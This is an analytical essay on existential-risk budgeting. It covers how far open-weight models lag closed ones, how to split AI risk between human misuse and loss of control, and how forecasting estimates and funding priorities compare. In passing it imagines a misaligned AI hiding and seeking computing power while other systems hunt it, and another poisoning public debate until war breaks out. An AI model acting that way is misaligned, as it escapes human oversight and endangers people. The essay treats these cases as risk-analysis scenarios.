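Most human attackers who wanted an AI that nobody could switch off would have to use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long such models take to match the scores of the best closed models. On December 3, 2026, the strongest open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

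Other estimates are somewhat longer. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026, compared with three months in one of its earlier estimates. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. The gap also varies from month to month. In October, Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model had outscored every closed model except one on a leading index, though its weights were not yet public. All these figures are for general ability, and the lag in biology could differ.

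A three-month head start is slightly shorter than the 100 days that vaccine developers are aiming for, and about a tenth of the time Snyder-Beattie allows for his plan. Defenders could use it to fix software or study what a new model can do, but not to make and distribute hundreds of millions of masks. The protection is also temporary, because once a downloadable model is good enough to help with a particular attack, it remains good enough however far ahead the best closed models move.

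Even if open-weight models caught up completely, defenders would usually have far more computing power, money and people. That advantage would be smaller against an attacker who stole a leading company's best model and had the hardware to run it, and might disappear if the attacker was a government or the company itself. It would also shrink after a collapse, because defenders would lose the large data centres that run the best models.

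The difference could also shrink if one company's AI became misaligned while its rivals' systems stayed loyal, because the misaligned AI would face capable defenders too. It would have to hide and find computing power while other AIs searched for it, much like a human fugitive, although it could not catch a disease or grow old.

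## Dividing AI risk between misuse and loss of control

Someone drawing up a risk budget can count an AI-assisted human attack under AI, under pandemics or, by mistake, under both. Readers can easily miss this choice because most budgets give little more than each threat's name and probability.

### Ord's two rows

Toby Ord's table in *The Precipice* gives unaligned AI a one in ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe within 100 years, and engineered pandemics a one in 30 chance. Michael Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, could not find an exact definition of "unaligned AI" in the book. The term most obviously means an AI that isn't trying to do what its operators want. Aird thought it might also cover an AI that tries but makes a catastrophic mistake, one that gives people what they think they value rather than what they would value on reflection,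 or one that causes harm as a by-product, for example by upsetting the balance between nuclear powers. He thought it might include misuse too, where an AI faithfully serves a malicious owner.

Ord's chapter is mostly about an AI seizing control, and it mentions deliberate misuse among "other threats". Aird could not tell whether Ord's one-in-ten estimate included misuse, whether Ord considered misuse negligible, or whether he had not estimated it. The same table includes a risk of one in a billion, so misuse would have to be extremely unlikely to count as negligible. If Ord left it out for some other reason, his table understates the danger from AI.

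Under the heading of pandemics, *The Precipice Revisited* discusses language models that help bioterrorists. Ord says they don't change the risk qualitatively, because biotechnology was already spreading to people with fewer skills, so an AI-assisted pandemic would presumably belong to his one in 30 estimate for engineered pandemics. A tyranny that depended on AI might belong to neither row, because Ord has a separate category for other man-made risks, including dystopias, which he puts at one in 50.

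Moving attacks from one row to another would affect the smaller row most. Suppose that half of Ord's risk from engineered pandemics comes from attacks that would fail without AI. Counting those attacks as AI risk would raise the AI row from 10% to 11.7% and cut the pandemic row from 3.3% to 1.7%. Ord says each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, so the change in the AI row would be small compared with the uncertainty. But a funder that followed the table might halve its spending on pandemics, even though the threat from these weapons would be the same.

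### Categories that overlap

Metaculus, a public forecasting site, asks which kind of threat would be responsible if a global catastrophe killed at least a tenth of humanity. At one point the forecasts for the categories added up to 132%. Some of the extra 32 points may come from events that fit two categories, such as a pandemic that someone designed with AI. If half of the 27% for biological catastrophes also counted as AI, that would explain 13 or 14 of those points. But the questions attracted different numbers of forecasters, which alone could have produced the surplus, so we can't tell from the total how much AI risk is biological.

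The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked in 2022 how likely AI was to "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000". Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives no separate figures for an AI acting on its own and an AI that a person directs to kill. An AI-designed disease could also fit the organisers' question about engineered pathogens. They asked that question in a survey after the main tournament because their funders worried about spreading dangerous information.

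These forecasts still give a rough measure of the survivor asymmetry. The forecasts define a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Dividing the chance of extinction by the chance of a catastrophe shows how likely forecasters thought a catastrophe would be to leave almost nobody alive.

| Threat by 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
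|---|---|---|---|
| AI, according to AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| AI, according to superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear war, according to superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Engineered pathogens, according to superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |

The ratios are approximate because they compare medians from separate questions, but superforecasters apparently thought an AI catastrophe was about 14 times as likely to end in extinction as one from an engineered pathogen. Anyone who counts an AI-assisted attack as an AI catastrophe and applies the AI ratio is assuming that the attackers could kill the survivors as an AI might, while counting it as a pathogen catastrophe assumes that they mostly could not.

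The tournament's categories do not add up either, but here the total is larger than the sum. When the organisers asked about extinction from any cause, the superforecasters' median was 1%, about twice the sum of the figures for AI, nuclear war, disease and natural disasters. Some of the difference could come from threats that nobody asked about, and the medians for separate causes don't have to add up to the median for the total. Subtracting the known categories from a total is therefore not a safe way to estimate the risk from misuse.

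### A model that separates the two

*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* (2023), an entry in Open Philanthropy's essay contest on AI risk, is unusual because it gives estimates for both loss of control and other AI catastrophes. All its figures assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any economically valuable mental task as well as a professional, arrives by 2070. The calculation has four steps.

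1. Estimate the chance of any AI catastrophe. Metaculus forecasters gave a 38% chance that at least a tenth of humanity would die within some five-year period by 2100, and a 46% chance that AI would be the cause of such a disaster. Multiplying the two gives 17%. Dividing by 65%, the assumed chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070, gives 26%.
2. Sort the possible catastrophes into 16 scenarios, according to whether competition is intense, whether AI improves quickly, whether one system dominates and whether the AI is aligned. For example, intense competition (60%), fast improvement (50%), one dominant system (60%) and misalignment (70%) multiply to 12.6%.
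3. Guess how much of the danger in each scenario comes from loss of control. The guesses run from 1%, with mild competition and a single aligned AI that improved slowly, to 70%, with intense competition and several misaligned AIs that improved quickly. The weighted average is 35%, which makes loss of control 9.1 of the 26 points and everything else 16.9.
4. Guess how often humanity would fail to recover. For loss of control the guesses go up to 80%. For other catastrophes they stay between 20% and 55%, on the grounds that pandemics and nuclear wars are devastating but an AI still under human control would probably have some limits on the damage it could do.

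| | Loss of control | Other AI catastrophes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity does not recover | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% |
| Humanity recovers | 3.3% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| Total | 9.1% | 16.9% | 26.0% |

(Rounding explains the small differences in the sums.)

The first step, dividing by 65%, probably makes the total too high because it assumes that no AI catastrophe would happen in a world without artificial general intelligence by 2070. AI could do great harm without reaching that level. The essay also notes that its 11.7% is close to the 12% that Metaculus forecasts imply for AI disasters that kill at least 95% of humanity. The two figures are less similar than they look, because only the 11.7% assumes artificial general intelligence by 2070. With the same assumption, the 12% would be about 18%.

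These problems affect the total more than the split, which comes almost entirely from the guesses in steps three and four. The essay acknowledges that it uses single figures instead of ranges and that others should test its claims. Its even split is best read as one informed opinion, and because the essay explains its reasoning, readers can change the parts they disagree with.

### What else is in the second group

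Attacks by people who want everyone dead are only a small part of the essay's category of other AI catastrophes. The category also includes several outcomes, some of which need not kill anyone: nuclear war that AI makes more likely, stable totalitarian rule, AI propaganda that leaves societies unable to act together, and a future in which people permanently settle for poor values or institutions.

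The boundary between misuse and loss of control is awkward in places. The essay would count a war that automated military systems escalated by accident as loss of control, but not an arms buildup that people deliberately sped up with AI. Mixed cases also count as loss of control, such as a misaligned AI that poisoned public debate until a nuclear war broke out. An obedient agent that went on killing after its owner died would probably count too, because people could no longer stop it. The human attack most like one by a misaligned AI would then already be classed as loss of control.

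David Manheim, the biosecurity researcher who doubts that any disease could kill everyone, criticised the essay in the comments. He saw no clear reason why a pandemic made with AI would differ from those people already prepare for. He thought that if nobody had lost control of the AI, the usual defences of early detection, quarantine, contact tracing and rapid vaccine production would still be appropriate. He added that everyone already agreed on keeping AI away from nuclear weapons, and that the essay omitted cyberattacks. The reply was that AI might produce much more novel strains, with the concession that talking to a few researchers would have improved the work.

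Manheim's objection applies to recovery as well as to the likelihood of catastrophe. The essay suggests that humanity might not recover from a pandemic that killed 95% of people, because survivors would lack fossil fuels they could extract without heavy machinery. That would leave about 400 million people, 500 times the number at which Luisa Rodriguez considers extinction fairly unlikely. The essay can still call the result existential because it requires only a less than even chance of returning to earlier levels within 1,000 years. Ord's stricter test is whether humanity would be more likely to go extinct than to rebuild civilisation, and far fewer pandemics would meet it.

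### How much depends on recovery

The essay's figures make it possible to see how much the budget would change if human attackers were better or worse at preventing recovery. For each group:

existential risk = P(catastrophe) × P(no recovery | catastrophe)

For loss of control, a 9.1% chance of a catastrophe times a 63% chance of no recovery gives 5.7%. For the second group, 16.9% times about 36% gives 6.0%. The table varies only the second group's chance of no recovery.

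| Chance of no recovery in the second group | Existential risk from that group | Total existential risk | Second group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36%, as published | 6.0% | 11.7% | 51% |
| 63%, the same as for loss of control | 10.6% | 16.3% | 65% |
| 5% | 0.8% | 6.5% | 13% |

A single assumption about survivors can therefore make the second group either the main source of existential risk from AI or a minor one. The 5% is only an illustration. It is higher than the superforecasters' ratio for engineered pathogens, but that ratio covered only extinction, not other outcomes from which humanity might fail to recover.

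However, the range is wider than the evidence about human attackers can justify, because that evidence applies to only part of the group. It gives no reason to think that people would recover from a stable dictatorship, which is dangerous because it might never end. Suppose that people attacking with biological weapons accounted for a third of the 16.9 points, or 5.6, and that these attacks initially had the group's average chance of no recovery. If the attacks' chance of no recovery fell to 5%, the second group would still make up 43% of existential risk from AI, and if it rose to 63%, the share would be 57%.

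The risk from biological misuse therefore depends heavily on how closely attackers resemble a misaligned AI, and would be nearly 13 times as large at 63% as at 5%. This resemblance matters much less for the total risk from misuse if most of that risk comes from rulers and wars.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

More recent surveys mostly give figures for AI risk as a whole. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of experts, superforecasters and the public in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. Catastrophe again means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In the rapid case, the median estimate for a catastrophe from any cause was 15%.

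The institute also calculated the share of total risk that each respondent attributed to AI. The median was about 30% with slow progress and 67% with rapid progress. Some respondents with high shares argued that AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it was hard to imagine one without it. Others treated the main non-AI threats as dangerous in their own right. Two respondents might therefore agree on how likely a nuclear war was but have very different shares, because only one of them counted it as an AI catastrophe.

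Those figures don't separate misuse from misalignment, but the survey has some evidence on tyranny. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Countries have recovered from authoritarian rule many times, so this outcome would be far from an existential catastrophe. But the estimate suggests that experts take seriously some of the less deadly dangers in the contest essay's second group.

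For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts about 24 AI risks. The experts thought that dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and the centralisation of power would each be more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm even if people took pragmatic steps to reduce them. According to the University of Queensland (2026), "catastrophic" harm includes more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. A million deaths is about 0.01% of humanity, so these percentages cover much smaller disasters than Ord's and shouldn't be compared directly with them.

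Richard Moulange's estimate also has to be converted into extinction risk. In January 2026 he told 80,000 Hours that the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic that year was about 1 to 2%, and that experts consulted by the Forecasting Research Institute had reached a similar figure. He expects the chance to rise a lot within a few years. If it stayed at 1.5% a year, the chance of at least one such pandemic within ten years would be about 14%. If one in a hundred of these pandemics caused extinction, an invented figure that is probably too high, they would add about 0.14 percentage points of extinction risk.

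Andrew Snyder-Beattie's 1 to 3% is already an estimate of the chance of a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival. He told 80,000 Hours that even if AI had a 30% chance of causing extinction, biological risks would be at most about ten times less important. He also agreed that the two risks were connected. If both percentages include pandemics that an AI helped to make, adding them would count those pandemics twice.

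### The sceptics

Some critics think the main entries in these budgets are far too high. In *Exaggerating the risks*, the philosopher Thorstad (2023) examines Ord's case for a one in 30 chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics. Ord cites laboratory leaks, the Soviet weapons programme, cheaper biotechnology and Aum Shinrikyo. Thorstad replies that sceptics accept most of these facts and that Ord says little about how they lead to a permanent catastrophe. A laboratory leak, for instance, might cause something like the 1918 flu, which nobody considers existential. He adds that Ord emphasises the size of the Soviet programme but does not mention how far it fell short of a weapon that would change the outcome of a battle.

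Thorstad cites experts who see little evidence that amateur biology could cause disasters on this scale. One commenter answered that amateur biology in 2085 may be much more dangerous than it was in 2023, and that nobody could have direct evidence of this yet. That is a fair reason not to dismiss the risk, but it doesn't support an estimate of one in 30 over one in 3,000.

James Fodor, another critic of Ord, breaks the risk into steps. For pandemics, he assumes a 1% chance that a pathogen capable of extinction is possible at all, a 10% chance that people could make it within a century, and a 20% chance that somebody would make and release it. He then assumes a 10% chance that public health measures would fail and a 10% chance that medicine would. The product is two in a million, more than 10,000 times lower than Ord's figure. Long chains like this are sensitive to small changes, since doubling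 all five numbers would make the result 32 times larger. Fodor warns against taking the exact numbers very seriously.

For AI he multiplies a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence by three 10% chances: that it could overpower humanity, that it would have a reason to, and that the result would be extinction or lasting domination. This gives 0.05%. (Hadshar lists his estimate as 0.0005%, apparently because the product is 0.0005 before conversion to a percentage.)

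Fodor's estimates for both threats are much lower than Ord's, but AI makes up a larger share of their total. Ord rates unaligned AI three times as dangerous as engineered pandemics. The tournament's superforecasters rated AI 38 times as likely to cause extinction, and by Fodor's figures AI is 250 times as dangerous. A sceptic can therefore think that existential risk gets far too much money and that misaligned AI should get most of what remains after cuts. If AI-assisted pandemics are about as survivable as Fodor thinks other pandemics are, counting them as AI risk would barely change his total for AI.

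### From shares of risk to spending

Splitting a budget in proportion to risk makes sense only if money reduces each risk equally well. Snyder-Beattie's plan would lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point if it halved the 2% risk in the middle of his range. If AI posed a 30% risk, alignment researchers would achieve as much by eliminating a thirtieth of it. We can't tell which of these reductions would take less money just from knowing which risk is larger.

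Prevention can be even cheaper. Snyder-Beattie used to estimate a 1 to 2% chance of extinction from the persistent organism that worries Moulange. He has since lowered his estimate to perhaps 0.25%, largely because the scientists who might have built the organism learned of the danger and now mostly agree that nobody should. If he is right, discussion among scientists removed about as much risk as his whole plan might, without anyone having to stockpile masks. He spends most of his budget on prevention.

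The tournament's participants also treated the size of a risk and where to spend the next dollar as separate questions. Superforecasters thought nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, yet they gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000. When Hadshar and the institute surveyed them after the tournament and asked them to divide $50 billion as if nobody had yet spent anything, they put nuclear risk first. They may have believed that existing funders neglected AI.

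A different split would still affect where additional funding should go. If human attackers could prevent recovery about as well as a misaligned AI, funders would have reason to move money towards access safeguards, which keep dangerous capabilities away from people who would misuse them. These include refusals, checks on who is using a model, and protection against its theft. If attackers usually left survivors who could rebuild, the case for funding alignment would be stronger, at least for funders whose main concern is extinction.

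Funders who care mainly about people alive today would see it differently, because preventing a catastrophe could be worth a great deal to them even if it had no effect on the risk of extinction. In the contest essay's model, the most likely kind of AI catastrophe, at 10.9%, is one in which humans don't lose control of AI and humanity recovers. Any such catastrophe would kill at least 800 million people.

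Alignment research also does little to stop a person from misusing an AI that obeys them. The contest essay suggests giving leaders more time to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and regulating the use of AI in biological research that could also produce weapons. Neither would do much about tyranny, so a funder who accepted the essay's 6.0% estimate could address only part of that risk through biosecurity and nuclear policy.

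Access safeguards may lose much of their value as models spread. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, Moulange thinks the most promising protection for downloadable models is to leave dangerous biological data out of their training. Undoing this would currently take hundreds of thousands of dollars of computing, but he expects the cost to fall to thousands within two years. He recommends spending a year trying to build better safeguards for such models and, if that fails, putting the money into other defences.

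### Measures against both attackers

Some defences would help whether the attacker was a person or an AI. A misaligned AI without its own laboratory would have to buy DNA from a supplier, as a terrorist group would, so Moulange wants suppliers to check what their customers order. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, where he worked at the time, found that compulsory checks would be worth their cost to Britain even if no other country required them. He also wants better methods for working out who engineered a pathogen. These might deter a government that feared retaliation, though not attackers willing to die. If an AI was responsible, the same methods would let people identify which system to shut down.

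Some people who worry about misalignment dismiss biological defences because they expect a superintelligence to get round them. Wiblin accepted that this might happen after a very sudden leap in ability. But if AI improves gradually, he said, a rogue system would be only somewhat ahead of the people and computers working against it, and each extra obstacle would make an attack less attractive. Moulange added that even a superintelligence would need physical equipment and people to operate it. Both arguments are strongest for an AI that has to attack before it has its own industry, because masks and DNA checks would do little against one that already ran the world's factories.

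The division between misuse and misalignment matters less for defences that work against both. Suppose that biological weapons accounted for a third of the existential risk in each of the contest essay's groups, or 1.9 percentage points from loss of control and 2.0 from everything else. A defence that halved both would remove about two points, and moving half a point from one group to the other wouldn't change that. Funders could pay for it without first settling how far a human attacker resembles a misaligned AI.

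They would still have to agree on who pays. When Manheim said that Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme already did quite a lot of work on AI, the reply was that a search of its grants database in May 2023 had found nothing. Manheim explained that broader biosecurity grants funded much of the work, and that some of the funder's own staff were doing it. By 2025, Snyder-Beattie's programme was funding checks on DNA orders and research into keeping AI models from revealing how to make biological weapons. Someone looking only at grants labelled as AI safety might have missed all this work and concluded that nobody was working on the problem.
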